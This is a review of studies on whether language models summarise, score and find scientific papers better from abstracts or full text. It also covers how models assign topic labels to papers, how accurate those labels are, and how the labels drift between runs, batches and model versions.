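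This is good evidence that abstracts are enough for a short, general account of a gene. The descriptions are brief, with about five supported claims per gene, so they had little room for extra findings. It is weaker evidence that full text adds nothing of value, because more than half of the papers were missing and the 16.2% would probably have been higher with all of them.

It is also unclear what source text the judge had when it compared the two versions. In an earlier test, it decided whether Affinage's description or the one in UniProt, a standard protein database, was better supported by the abstracts of the retrieved papers. If the judge still had only abstracts in the full-text test, it could not have confirmed details from the body of a paper, and might have counted those details against the full-text version.

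### Answers to questions about treatments

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reach the same conclusions as medical experts who have read the same studies. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model compares an outcome, such as the rate of strokes, under two treatments. It can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same under the first treatment, that the effect is uncertain, or that there is not enough data.

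The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each Cochrane conclusion. They had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and used abstracts for the rest. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the Cochrane answer 62.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1.

Polzak and colleagues then ran the test again with abstracts only. Most of the weakest models improved. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a model with extra medical training, improved the most, by 24.8 points. The best models usually did better with full text, but the differences were smaller. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with full text, a difference of about 14 questions.

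HuatuoGPT's gain with abstracts may have come from following the required answer format more often, rather than from understanding the text much better. The researchers marked any answer outside the five permitted options as wrong, and in the main test, this model gave a permitted answer less than 60% of the time. It could also take only about 16,000 tokens at once, so the researchers fed it longer studies in pieces and had it revise its answer after each one. Abstracts rarely required this procedure, which may have made the format easier for the model to follow.

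The way Polzak and colleagues chose the questions probably reduced the benefit of full text. They kept a question only if the texts they had contained the necessary numbers. Most rejected questions failed because the abstracts omitted the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. A model would have needed the full papers to answer those questions.

Full text also did not guarantee that a model would identify weaknesses in a study. One question was whether daily tests at school led to more infections than ten days of isolation at home among pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. Cochrane's reviewers considered the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got the question wrong despite having the full article. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference and did not mention the missing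 results.

### Scoring, ranking and finding papers

In four studies from 2026, researchers compared abstracts with full text as input for models that scored, ranked or searched for papers, but not for models that summarised them. A model could guess from the way an abstract is written that the paper is good, yet be unable to report the paper's results correctly.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used 58 journal articles from one department at the University of Sheffield that members of the department had already rated. ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times from its title and abstract and 30 times from its full text. The researchers also tried full text without the references and, for Gemini, the PDF.

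The models' average scores rose with the human ratings for every input, and no input was consistently best. The study covered only 58 articles, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The PDF was the only version with all the text, figures and references, but it did not help Gemini, which gave a score of exactly 3 in 95% of its attempts. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models' scores are guesses at quality based on surface patterns, since the models do about as well without most of the paper.

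The models also wrote a report with each score, and two of the researchers read a selection of the reports for 15 articles. When ChatGPT-4o had only the abstract, it sometimes criticised a paper for problems that did not exist. One report recommended more detail about the sample size, the participants and the coding of the data, all of which was missing from the abstract but included in the full paper.

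This is the most relevant result for summaries in the four studies, although it comes from examples rather than a count. A summariser asked for a paper's limitations could make the same mistake if it has only the abstract. For example, the lomavine abstract does not explain how patients recorded their migraine days, and a model might report this omission as a weakness of the trial.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-OSS-120B's average score rose from 2.46 with the title and abstract to 2.61 with the full text. The average from Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 2.69 to 2.94. The journals ranked in almost the same order by average score with either input, but some topics gained more than others. For instance, GPT-OSS-120B's scores tended to rise less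 for articles that mention patients. The study has no human scores for these articles, so it can't show which input gives more accurate scores.

Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, wanted to identify papers that a machine-learning conference might narrowly accept or reject, so that these could get an extra reviewer. They had a model repeatedly choose the better of two papers and turned its choices into a ranking. They then compared the papers near the acceptance line in this ranking with those near the line in the conference's own decisions and review scores.

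In a test on 100 papers, the two groups overlapped more when the model had full papers than when it had abstracts. The overlap was about 40% versus 30% with groups of 20 papers, and 70% versus 66% with groups of 50. Both differences amount to about two papers and could easily be due to chance.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, tested whether AI can find earlier papers that would help with a new research project. They asked the leaders of 207 computer science projects which papers had helped or could have helped. In one part of the study, a GPT-4.1 search agent looked for these papers and could read either abstracts or more of the text. Reading more changed the share of useful papers in its top 20 results by at most four percentage points. Kim and colleagues think the main difficulty is knowing what to search for, and reading more of each paper doesn't help if the agent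 never finds the right one.

### The cost of reading full papers

In the tests by Evgin and colleagues, the average eLife article had 14,046 tokens, about 65 times as many as the average abstract, which had 217. For PLOS, the average article had 8,902 tokens, about 26 times the abstract's 349.

The difference in running time was smaller, partly because writing a summary takes time whatever the input. Prompting with abstracts was about 8 times as fast on PLOS and 2.5 times as fast on eLife. These timings are puzzling because Qwen took about 21 seconds to summarise each eLife article and 96 seconds for each PLOS article, even though the eLife articles are longer. The ratios may therefore reflect that particular set-up more than the effect of using full text in general.

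Reading is only part of the cost of a system like Affinage. The average cost per gene was $0.13, and writing the description cost about 2.4 times as much as reading the abstracts. If reading became 15 times as expensive and the cost of writing stayed the same, the total would rise about fivefold, to about $0.66 per gene. The cost for all the genes would rise from about $2,500 to nearly $13,000.

In their main experiment, Epstein and colleagues paid about $120 for 20,000 comparisons by GPT-5-mini, a cheap model. Each comparison included up to ten pages from two papers, so reading one paper once cost around 0.3 cents. At that rate, reading the 300,000 papers in the ACM's library project would cost around $900, plus the cost of writing the summaries. Getting permission to use the papers and extracting clean text from them may well be bigger obstacles than the price of tokens.

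### Why the results differ

The table lists the comparisons in the order above.

| Study | Task | Models | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evgin and colleagues | Plain-language summaries | Qwen3.5-0.8B, MobileLLM-Pro-1B | 1,532 papers | Automatic scores | Abstracts better on average; factuality scores mixed |
| Lin and Yu | Plain-language summaries | Llama 3.1 in the final system | PLOS and eLife papers | Automatic scores | Abstracts better on factuality; abstracts with selected passages also did well |
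| Another 2025 BioLaySumm team | Plain-language summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | eLife papers | Automatic scores | Full text better on several measures |
| Di Bernardo and Cheeseman | Gene descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 100 genes | Number of findings; model judge | 16.2% more findings with full text; quality tied |
| Polzak and colleagues | Questions about treatments | 24 models | 284 questions | Agreement with Cochrane | Weak models mostly better with abstracts, strong ones with full text |
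| Langfeldt and colleagues | Quality scores | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 papers | Correlation with human ratings | No clear difference |
| Thelwall | Quality scores | GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 27B | 73,489 papers | Average score, without human ratings | Higher scores with full text |
| Epstein and colleagues | Ranking papers | GPT-5-mini | 100 papers | Overlap with conference decisions | Full text slightly better |
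| Kim and colleagues | Finding useful papers | GPT-4.1 | 100 questions | Useful papers in the top 20 | Little difference |

The findings may disagree because weak models cannot handle long texts. MedEvidence provides the best evidence for this because all the models answered the same questions. The BioLaySumm results also fit, since the eight-billion-parameter Llama did better with full text on several measures, while the one-billion-parameter MobileLLM did much worse with it. Qwen, the smallest model in the table, is a partial exception. It scored higher on two of the three factuality measures with full articles, possibly because it copied from them.

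Model strength seems to explain the cases in which full text did serious harm, but not why strong models gain so little from it. The Claude models in Affinage were far more capable than any in MedEvidence, yet the judge rated their descriptions no better with full papers.

A second explanation is that many of the tasks require little information from outside the abstract. Affinage requires the main facts about a gene, which abstracts usually contain. The PLOS summaries probably make much the same points as the abstracts, so a model would gain little by adding points from the rest of the paper. Judging a paper's quality may also depend largely on features visible in the abstract.

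Ter Riet and colleagues found that abstracts rarely mention limitations, so a summary that has to include them should benefit much more from full text than the tasks in the table did. ChatGPT's mistaken criticisms also support this explanation, because they were about details that the abstract did not cover.

MedEvidence could test this explanation more directly, because its creators labelled each question by whether full text was available and necessary to answer it. If the explanation is right, strong models should gain a lot from full text on the questions that need it and almost nothing on the others. But Polzak and colleagues report the comparison only for all questions combined.

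The third possible reason is the text used for scoring, which decided the result in the ten-claim lomavine example. It could also have affected both studies most often relevant to summaries. Evgin and colleagues don't specify the source text for their factuality measures, and Di Bernardo and Cheeseman don't specify what text their judge had when it compared the two sets of descriptions.

The choice of text to score against can't explain every difference between abstract and full-text input. In MedEvidence, the correct answers came from Cochrane and were the same for both inputs, yet weak and strong models still benefited from different inputs. For summaries, none of these studies scored the same set against both the abstract and the full paper, so the size of the effect is unknown. Evgin and colleagues could measure it without generating new summaries by rerunning their three factuality measures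 with each text in turn.

None of the studies in the table had experts check single-paper summaries that a current frontier model had written once from the abstract and once from the full text. Such a test would use the same papers, prompt and length limit for both inputs. Specialists who did not know which input the model had received would check every claim against the full paper and note important omissions. If an abstract is accurate and complete, the two summaries may hardly differ, so the test should include many papers whose abstracts omit limitations or side effects, or contradict the results.

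## How models assign topic labels and how accurate the labels are

A model can word a topic label for each paper, name a whole group of similar papers at once, or choose from a fixed list. The same papers can end up with quite different labels. Take four invented ones:

- Paper A is the lomavine trial.
- Paper B tests whether a regular bedtime reduces migraine in teenagers.
- Paper C trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict migraine attacks from people's phone use.
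- Paper D trains a neural network to find cracks in photographs of bridges. Its abstract mentions that similar networks can read brain scans.

### Labelling each paper freely

The model receives one paper's title and abstract, with an instruction such as "Give the main topic in up to four words". It returns an open-vocabulary label, which is a phrase in its own words. The software then moves on to the next paper, usually without showing the model any earlier papers or labels.

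The model might label Paper A "migraine prevention", B "adolescent headache", C "neural networks" and D "bridge inspection". Each label is defensible on its own, but someone who searches the labels for "migraine" will find only Paper A. With this method, nobody has to draw up a list of labels, and the model can name a subject too new to be on one. But the wording varies from paper to paper and from run to run.

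### Naming groups of similar papers

This method takes the whole collection as input. Software converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for papers on similar subjects. A clustering program then groups papers with similar numbers. The software picks keywords and titles to represent each group, a language model turns them into a name, and every paper in the group gets that name.

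The program might put Papers A, B and C in one group and D in its own. If the model names the larger group "migraine prevention", the name fits A and B but not C, which is about predicting attacks.

Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, applied this procedure to 15,000 papers in each of four fields. To name each group, they gave an OpenAI model the 12 most distinctive keywords, the three most common journals and the titles of three highly cited papers. Software rejected a name and had the model try again if the name was too long, was already used for another group, or fitted another group at least as well as its own.

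A language model can also help group the papers. In *SciTopic*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) pick out papers that could belong to more than one group and, for each one, ask a model which of two other papers is closer in subject. They use its answers to train the program that computes the embeddings. Their system describes each finished group with a list of key terms rather than a name.

OpenAlex's topics also began as groups, but of papers that cite one another. Leiden University researchers built the groups and used to describe each one with five characteristic terms. Users often wanted a single term, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo name all 4,521 groups, as Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications* explains. OpenAlex now labels papers from a fixed, slightly shorter list of these names.

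### Choosing from a fixed list

The model receives a paper's title and abstract along with the list, and chooses one or more terms from the list. Suppose the list contains "Migraine", "Sleep", "Machine learning", "Bridges" and "Brain imaging". The table compares a good set of choices with the labels from the other two methods.

| Paper | Free label | Group name | Terms from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
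| A: lomavine | Migraine prevention | Migraine prevention | Migraine |
| B: bedtimes | Adolescent headache | Migraine prevention | Migraine; Sleep |
| C: phone use | Neural networks | Migraine prevention | Migraine; Machine learning |
| D: bridges | Bridge inspection | Bridge inspection | Bridges; Machine learning |

A search for "Migraine" now finds all three migraine papers, and a search for "Machine learning" finds both neural networks.

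A list of five terms fits easily into a prompt, but real lists can be far longer. *MATCH* (Raimondi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that labels papers from the publisher MDPI using about 114,000 concepts, which fall under OpenAlex's topics. The software compares parts of the title, abstract and authors' keywords with the concepts and keeps at most 250 candidates. Fixed rules remove duplicates and concepts from unrelated fields. A language model then picks up to ten of the rest and ranks them. For a paper on pharmacists providing palliative care in rural Scotland, the software found 206 candidates, the rules cut them to 116 and the model chose eight.

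*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a system called DNB-AI-Project in which several language models each suggest keywords freely. Software then replaces each keyword with the closest term on the permitted list, and another model scores how relevant each term is to the paper.

### How labels go wrong

A label can be too broad to be useful, such as "Medicine" for the lomavine trial, or so narrow that it fits almost no other paper, such as "Lomavine". The right breadth depends on the collection. "Migraine" would distinguish Paper A well in a general medical library but not at all in a headache journal.

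A model given too little information can produce a wrong label. When Murray and colleagues gave a model only the top keyword, "extraction", for one group of plant-biology papers, it labeled the group "Data Extraction Techniques". With three more keywords, it produced "Natural Product Bioactivity Evaluation", which is much closer to the group's actual subject of useful chemicals from plants.

The label "neural networks" describes Paper C's method, but most readers would want its topic, migraine. A computer scientist might be looking for that method, so the label can be useful. Making it the paper's only label is a mistake, because nobody interested in migraine will then find the paper.

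A model can also base a label on a passing mention, so Paper D might get "Brain imaging" because of one remark in its abstract. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports a similar error in a different task, choosing papers for reviews of research on software. A model accepted a paper about managing type 1 diabetes only because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

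A group's name may fit only its most typical papers, as "migraine prevention" does for Papers A to C. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (Smetana and Khazanovich, 2026) reports an extreme case among engineering papers. A model named a group of 132 papers "Water Sustainability" and described it as being about how to govern water purification. When the model then classified the abstracts one by one, it assigned only 16.7% of them to that topic.

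The papers used to represent a group may not be typical of it. In one of Murray and colleagues' cancer groups, the keywords were about heart failure and other heart problems, but the three highly cited papers were about cancer drugs. Given only the titles, the model named the group "Epigenetic Cancer Therapy" and, after the software rejected that as too vague, "Targeted Epigenetic Oncology". Given the keywords and journals as well, it chose "Onco-Cardiology". Across the plant-biology groups, the software flagged an average of 6.4 names per run as too vague when the model had only titles, compared with 0.1 when it had all the information.

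A model told to choose from a fixed list can still return a label that isn't on it. D'Souza and colleagues had GPT-4o choose subjects from a library's list, and for some records it returned badly formatted subject codes, so they had to run it again. Software can easily catch this error. *Better Recommendations* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's suggestions against the Library of Congress's online list of subject headings, and MATCH accepts only concepts from the candidates it gave the model. Neither check tests whether a permitted label suits the paper.

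### Whether a name identifies its group

Murray and colleagues tested whether people could match labels to groups. For 50 groups in each field, an annotator saw the group's main journals and papers and chose from four labels, the right one and three from other groups in the same field. Annotators did this once with names written by a 2024 version of GPT-4o and once with the 12 keywords. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

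| Field | Correct with keywords | Correct with model-written names |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 94% | 82% |

Across all four fields, annotators made 173 correct matches out of 200 with keywords and 166 with names. The names did about as well and are much shorter. Annotators said that the keywords took longer to use, and that they often just looked for a word that appeared in both the keywords and the papers' titles, so a high score for keywords doesn't necessarily mean that people understood what the group was about.

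The test was fairly easy, though, because the three wrong labels were random, and "migraine prevention" is easier to tell from "childhood leukaemia" than from "migraine treatment". The model had also seen the same titles and journals as the annotators when it wrote the names. This should have given the names an advantage, yet they did better in only one field.

### Sixteen topics for engineering papers

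A topic name can identify a group of papers well and still be wrong for many of them. Smetana and Khazanovich checked labels on individual papers, using 1,519 engineering articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

The software sorted the abstracts into seven groups, and GPT-4o mini wrote a topic title and description for each group. The model then assigned every abstract to one of the seven topics without being told which group it came from. A topic was kept if the model assigned at least 60% of its group's abstracts to it. The software then regrouped the remaining abstracts, and the process was repeated. After nine rounds there were 16 topics, and about 10% of the papers were left as "Other".

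The two researchers then read 303 of the abstracts and ranked the three best topics for each, without seeing the model's choice. The model's label matched their top choice 52.5% of the time and was among their three choices 75.9% of the time. Random picks from 16 topics would score about 6% and 19%, respectively. The paper's abstract includes only the 75.9% figure.

Smetana and Khazanovich attribute much of the disagreement to papers that span several topics. Overlapping labels in the list, such as "Biomedical Engineering", "Bioengineering Innovations" and "Tissue Engineering", made this worse. The model matched the top human choice for 76% of the papers it labelled "Material Science", but for only 37% of those it labelled "Tissue Engineering".

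But overlap between topics can't be the whole explanation, because for about half of the "Tissue Engineering" papers, the researchers didn't include that topic even among their three choices. It was also the largest topic, so the model probably used it too freely.

### Tests with librarians and other experts

Library catalogues provide a much larger set of human labels to test against. D'Souza and colleagues ran a competition, LLMs4Subjects, using the catalogue of Germany's national library for science and technology. Fourteen teams submitted systems that used a record's title and abstract to suggest subjects from a list of about 200,000. Most of the records were for books and theses, so the results are only indirect evidence about papers.

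D'Souza and colleagues compared the suggestions with the subjects that librarians had assigned in the catalogue. For the best systems, only about 26% of the top five suggestions matched, partly because many records have fewer than five subjects, so even a perfect system couldn't score 100%.

Librarians then judged the suggestions for 122 records. They accepted 53% of the top five suggestions from DNB-AI-Project, the best system in this test. The figure rises to 74% if suggestions that were technically correct but irrelevant are included. The system had scored only 25% against the catalogue, so many of the suggestions counted as wrong in that comparison were probably good labels that librarians hadn't assigned.

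The ranking of systems also changed when librarians judged the labels. The system described in *Annif at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen, 2025) came first on the full list when compared with the catalogue, but fourth with the librarians. It relies mainly on older machine-learning methods and uses language models only to translate records and write extra training examples. Suominen and colleagues suggest that it had learned the catalogue's labelling patterns from its training records, while systems that relied more on language models found good subjects the catalogue lacked.

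In MATCH's evaluation, 22 experts judged labels for 110 papers from 11 fields. They considered 81.5% of the labels relevant when a Qwen model made the final choice and 83.3% when GPT-5.4 mini did. For the top five labels, the figure was about 89% with either model. These figures are higher than the librarians', but the standard was looser, because a label counted as relevant if it covered any topic of the paper. All 22 experts worked for MDPI, which built the system.

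OpenAlex's figures depend even more on the choice of test. Its new classifier is a small language model trained on two million works labelled by Claude Opus 5.5. It agreed with two AI judges on a work's main topic 81.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the old classifier. OpenAlex says this test favours the new classifier. The judges chose a topic by reading the title and abstract, whereas the old classifier had learned to predict which citation group a paper belonged to. A paper can cite the work in a group without being about the subject the group is named after.

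The gain is much smaller when measured against human labels. On arXiv papers, the new classifier's broad field matched the category their authors chose 83% of the time, up from 75%.

### When experts disagree

All these scores count the human labels as correct, but people often choose different ones. Two of Murray and colleagues' annotators chose the same name for only 38 of 50 plant-biology groups (76%). A system tested against both annotators could match both on those 38 groups but at most one on the other 12, so its average score could not exceed 88%.

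Raimondi and colleagues found that, overall, the two experts who checked a paper gave the same verdict on 76% of the labels. If about 82% of individual verdicts were favourable, both experts approved only about 70% of the labels. Agreement was 88% in biochemistry but 55% in mathematics, not much better than tossing a coin. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.87 in biochemistry and 0.22 in mathematics.

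The labels for mathematics papers also scored lower for relevance than those for biochemistry papers. This could mean that the system is worse at mathematics, or only that mathematicians disagree more about what counts as relevant. Each field had two experts and ten papers, so the difference could also be due to the particular experts chosen.

Labels in a catalogue can also be inconsistent because many librarians have added to it over the years. Suominen and colleagues suspect this is why no system in the competition scored above 0.35 on F1, which combines the share of suggestions that are correct with the share of correct subjects found. Their own software has scored above 0.5 on collections that librarians had labelled consistently.

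One response is to accept several labels, as Smetana and Khazanovich did with their three choices. This makes the test easier, so a study should report the strict score too. Another is to have experts judge each suggested label, which gives credit for good labels they wouldn't have thought of. But experts may also accept a label they would never have chosen.

### Title, abstract or full text

None of these evaluations uses the same human judgements to compare labels from abstracts with labels from full papers. Raimondi and colleagues left out the full text because it is harder to obtain and process. Other systems have used it, including BERTMeSH, a 2021 system for labelling biomedical papers.

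The second half of the PNAS study comes closest to a comparison. Smetana and Khazanovich split 1,490 of the papers into 18,636 passages and had the model assign each passage to one or more of the 16 topics. Three-quarters of the passages got more than one topic. "Tissue Engineering" made up a smaller share of the labels than it had for abstracts, and "Bioengineering Innovations" a larger share. They attribute this to abstracts tending to present a paper's area of application, while the body describes the techniques.

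Their human check covered only the abstracts, so the change doesn't show which labels were better. Each abstract also got one label, while each passage could get several, so the change may partly reflect the number of labels allowed.

In LLMs4Subjects, the librarians who built the catalogue could use the full text, but the competing systems could not. Some of the subjects the systems missed may therefore have appeared only in the body of a work, though there is no way to tell how many from the scores.

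A model would need the full paper to label the lomavine trial "Drug side effects", because the abstract doesn't mention side effects. But the full paper also describes the specialist clinic, the placebo and the statistics, and if a model gave each of them a label, "Migraine" would be harder to notice among subjects that few readers were looking for.

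## Why freely worded topic labels drift

A model can label the lomavine trial differently from one run to the next, even though the paper hasn't changed. This is *label drift*, a change in the wording, breadth or meaning of labels between runs, batches of papers or model versions. Someone looking at one paper may never notice it, but it disrupts searches and counts.

### Wording, breadth and meaning

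The mildest form of drift is a switch between synonyms, such as "migraine prevention" and "preventing migraine". In *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025), researchers used a small Llama model to name groups of accounts in which people described their experiences under flickering light. Repeated attempts gave variants such as "Imagery" and "Visuals", but the researchers found that the underlying themes stayed the same.

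A label can also become broader or narrower, as when the lomavine trial's label changes from "migraine" to "neurology". Both are correct, and a model's list of topics may well contain both. In *Topic Over Source* (2025), a list of 300 topics that a model drew from web text included both "Gaming" and "Entertainment", so a page about a video game could go under either.

A change in a label's meaning is the hardest kind of drift to notice because the wording can stay the same. "Migraine prevention" might cover only treatments in one batch of papers, and in the next also include phone apps that predict attacks. Even a defined term can be applied too broadly. MeSH (Medical Subject Headings), the National Library of Medicine's controlled vocabulary, includes the term "overdiagnosis", which means a correct diagnosis that doesn't help the patient. *Trends in use of the new MeSH term “overdiagnosis”*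 found papers under this term that were instead about overtreatment, wrong diagnoses or false-positive tests.

### Measuring drift

The simplest measure of drift is exact agreement, the share of papers that get an identical label in two runs. This works well for labels from a fixed list, but it exaggerates drift in freely worded labels because it counts synonyms as mismatches.

Software can instead compare the labels' embeddings, but someone still has to decide how similar two labels must be to count as the same. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had models find the main themes in customer feedback again and again, and matched themes whose names had a similarity of at least 0.82. They then calculated *theme churn*:

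theme churn = 1 − (2 × matched themes ÷ all themes in both runs)

If two runs each return five themes and two themes match, churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. In one set of runs with 100 feedback records, Claude Fable 5 had a churn of 0.55. The same answers gave 0.36 with a looser matching threshold of 0.76 and 0.81 with a stricter one of 0.90, so a churn figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

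Another sign of drift is that the number of distinct labels keeps rising as the model works through a collection. It should rise quickly at first and then level off as most papers fit existing labels. If it doesn't level off, the model may be giving new names to subjects it has already labeled, though the later papers may also cover new subjects.

The *adjusted Rand index* ignores label names and compares only which papers are grouped together. In this invented example, a model labels six papers twice. The last column shows an alternative second run in which one paper changes groups.

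| Paper | First run | Second run | Second run, one paper moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lomavine trial | Migraine prevention | Headache treatment | Headache treatment |
| 2. Trial of another migraine drug | Migraine prevention | Headache treatment | Headache treatment |
| 3. Regular bedtimes for teenagers with migraine | Sleep habits | Teenage sleep | Headache treatment |
| 4. Later school start times | Sleep habits | Teenage sleep | Teenage sleep |
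| 5. Cracks in bridges | Bridge safety | Structural inspection | Structural inspection |
| 6. Vibration in bridges | Bridge safety | Structural inspection | Structural inspection |

No label from the first run appears in the second, so exact agreement is 0. But the papers form the same three pairs both times. The index measures this by looking at every possible pair of papers, of which six papers make 15:

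expected pairs = pairs together in run 1 × pairs together in run 2 ÷ all pairs

adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both runs − expected pairs) ÷ (average number of pairs together per run − expected pairs)

Each run puts three pairs together, so chance would produce an average of 3 × 3 ÷ 15 = 0.6 shared pairs. All three pairs are shared, so the index is (3 − 0.6) ÷ (3 − 0.6) = 1.

When Paper 3 moves, the second run puts four pairs of papers together, three among Papers 1, 2 and 3 and one made up of the two bridge papers. Only two pairs are together in both runs. The number expected by chance is 3 × 4 ÷ 15 = 0.8, so the index is (2 − 0.8) ÷ (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44, while exact agreement is still 0.

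That is a large drop for one paper, partly because the collection is so small. Without the correction for chance, the score would be 0.80, because the two runs agree on 12 of the 15 pairs. Both runs keep most of those 12 pairs apart, which happens easily by chance.

The index has limits too, because it ignores what the labels mean. It would still be 1 if the second run had named the migraine papers "Bridge safety". It would fall if that run had called one bridge paper "structural inspection" and the other "inspecting structures", because it would count these synonyms as separate groups. A study of free labels therefore also needs a measure of meaning.

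### Randomness and changes of prompt

A model picks its words partly at random, so labels can change even when everything else stays the same. Smetana and Khazanovich had GPT-4o mini sort each of their engineering abstracts five times into topics it had already named. At least three of the five answers agreed for 96.2% of the abstracts. All five agreed for over half, but the rest got at least two different answers, even though the model was choosing from a short list. Taking the majority answer removes much of this noise but requires five times as many classifications.

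Names for fixed groups of papers seem to vary less. Murray and colleagues named their groups ten times with each prompt and model, then averaged the similarity in meaning between the sets of names. Back-calculated from their published scores, the average similarity between two runs with the same prompt was about 0.98.

Small changes to the prompt made little difference. Without an instruction to act as a librarian, the new names still had an average similarity of about 0.97 to the original names in all four fields. The average fell to about 0.92 when the prompt contained only the titles of three highly cited papers, without keywords or journals. These averages are hard to interpret because the study gives no score for unrelated labels, and a few groups' names could have changed completely even when the average was high.

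Repeated runs differ far more when the model has to find the themes as well as name them. Bagal and colleagues ran eight current models ten times on each of three questions about the same 100 feedback records. Average theme churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures probably overstate how much freely worded labels for papers would drift, because the questions asked for top themes, such as the five main reasons for giving feedback. A theme could disappear just by dropping from fifth place to sixth.

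### The order of the papers

Some systems show the model its earlier labels so that it can reuse them. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known example. The model reads one document at a time along with the current list of topics, and either picks a topic from the list or adds a new one. Each topic has a short name and a one-sentence description.

Letting the model reuse earlier topics reduces the number of synonyms but makes the result depend on which papers come first. If the model starts with the lomavine trial, it may create the topic "migraine" and later put the paper on predicting attacks from phone use there too. If it starts with the phone paper, it may create "machine learning" and later add the paper on cracks in bridges to that topic.

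Pham and colleagues tested this on summaries of bills in the US Congress. GPT-4 built a list of topics from 1,000 bills, and GPT-3.5 used the list to label about 15,000 others. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time and compared the new labels with the original ones.

| Change | Topics in the list | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 79 | 0.92 |
| Same bills in a different order | 118 | 0.63 |
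| Different sample of bills | 73 | 0.61 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.63 |
| Three more example topics in the prompt | 123 | 0.59 |

The identical rerun changed some labels even though the temperature was 0. Shuffling the bills had a much larger effect and added 39 topics. Yet the shuffled version matched people's categories almost as well as the original (0.40 against 0.42 on the same index). There was apparently more than one reasonable way to divide up the bills, and their order affected which one the model produced.

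These results come from old models and from bills rather than scientific papers. Smetana and Khazanovich shuffled their abstracts between rounds in case order mattered, but don't report how much difference it made.

Order may also matter less once the model has seen enough text. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a model built a list of the reasoning habits it found in other models' written reasoning, and researchers repeated this five times. Many habits appeared in only one or two of the lists early on, but most appeared in at least four after the sixth update.

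### Separate batches

A model often labels a large collection of papers in batches, which can run at the same time. If it labels each batch without access to the labels from the others, it may use "migraine prevention" in one batch and "headache drugs" in another for the same subject. It can also give different subjects the same label.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Topic Modeling* (2024) includes prompts for two ways to address this problem. One has the model merge the topics from all the batches at the end. The other gives the model the topics from earlier batches and asks it to reuse them where possible, but this makes the topics depend on the order of the batches again.

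Bagal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 analyse 1,000 feedback records in two ways: all at once, or in ten separate batches whose results it then combined. Theme churn was 0.84 with batches and 0.77 without. Batches did worse on two of the three questions and better on the third. Splitting the records probably added some instability, but most of it was present even without splitting.

Using the language model less may reduce drift. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two methods of building a list of categories in software engineering, running each five times on one small collection of texts. One method needed fewer calls to the model because it first grouped the texts by their embeddings, and its results generally varied less between runs.

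### New model versions

A new model may word labels differently or draw the boundaries between topics differently. Murray and colleagues compared topic names from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with names from older or smaller models. Average similarity was about 0.97 for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 0.96 for GPT-4o mini and 0.95 for GPT-3.5. Switching between the two versions of GPT-4o changed the names only slightly more than a rerun did. Even switching to GPT-3.5 changed them less than removing the keywords and journals from the prompt.

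This was a favourable test, because the groups of papers were fixed and came with keywords. Labels can vary more when a new model labels every paper from scratch.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping an old version of a model avoids the changes that new versions bring, but it may not be possible for long. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of widely used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42% of these mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after its retirement. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. A downloaded open-weight model avoids both problems, though its labels can still vary at random. Its users also have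 to run it themselves and do without the improvements in newer models.

A controlled vocabulary prevents new wording. Bagal and colleagues tested a similar approach, an agent that used stored categories and stored labels for each feedback record. With Opus 4.8, the agent's theme churn was 0.10, compared with 0.77 when the model started from scratch each time. This comparison overstates the benefit of stored categories, because the agent was mostly looking up earlier decisions. If the company rebuilt the categories, the instability could return.

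A fixed list may lack the right term. In the system described in *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025), the models suggested country names as keywords, but the library's list didn't include them, so the software matched them to unrelated subjects. Requiring a closer match didn't prevent this, and the team had to add about 109,000 names to the list.

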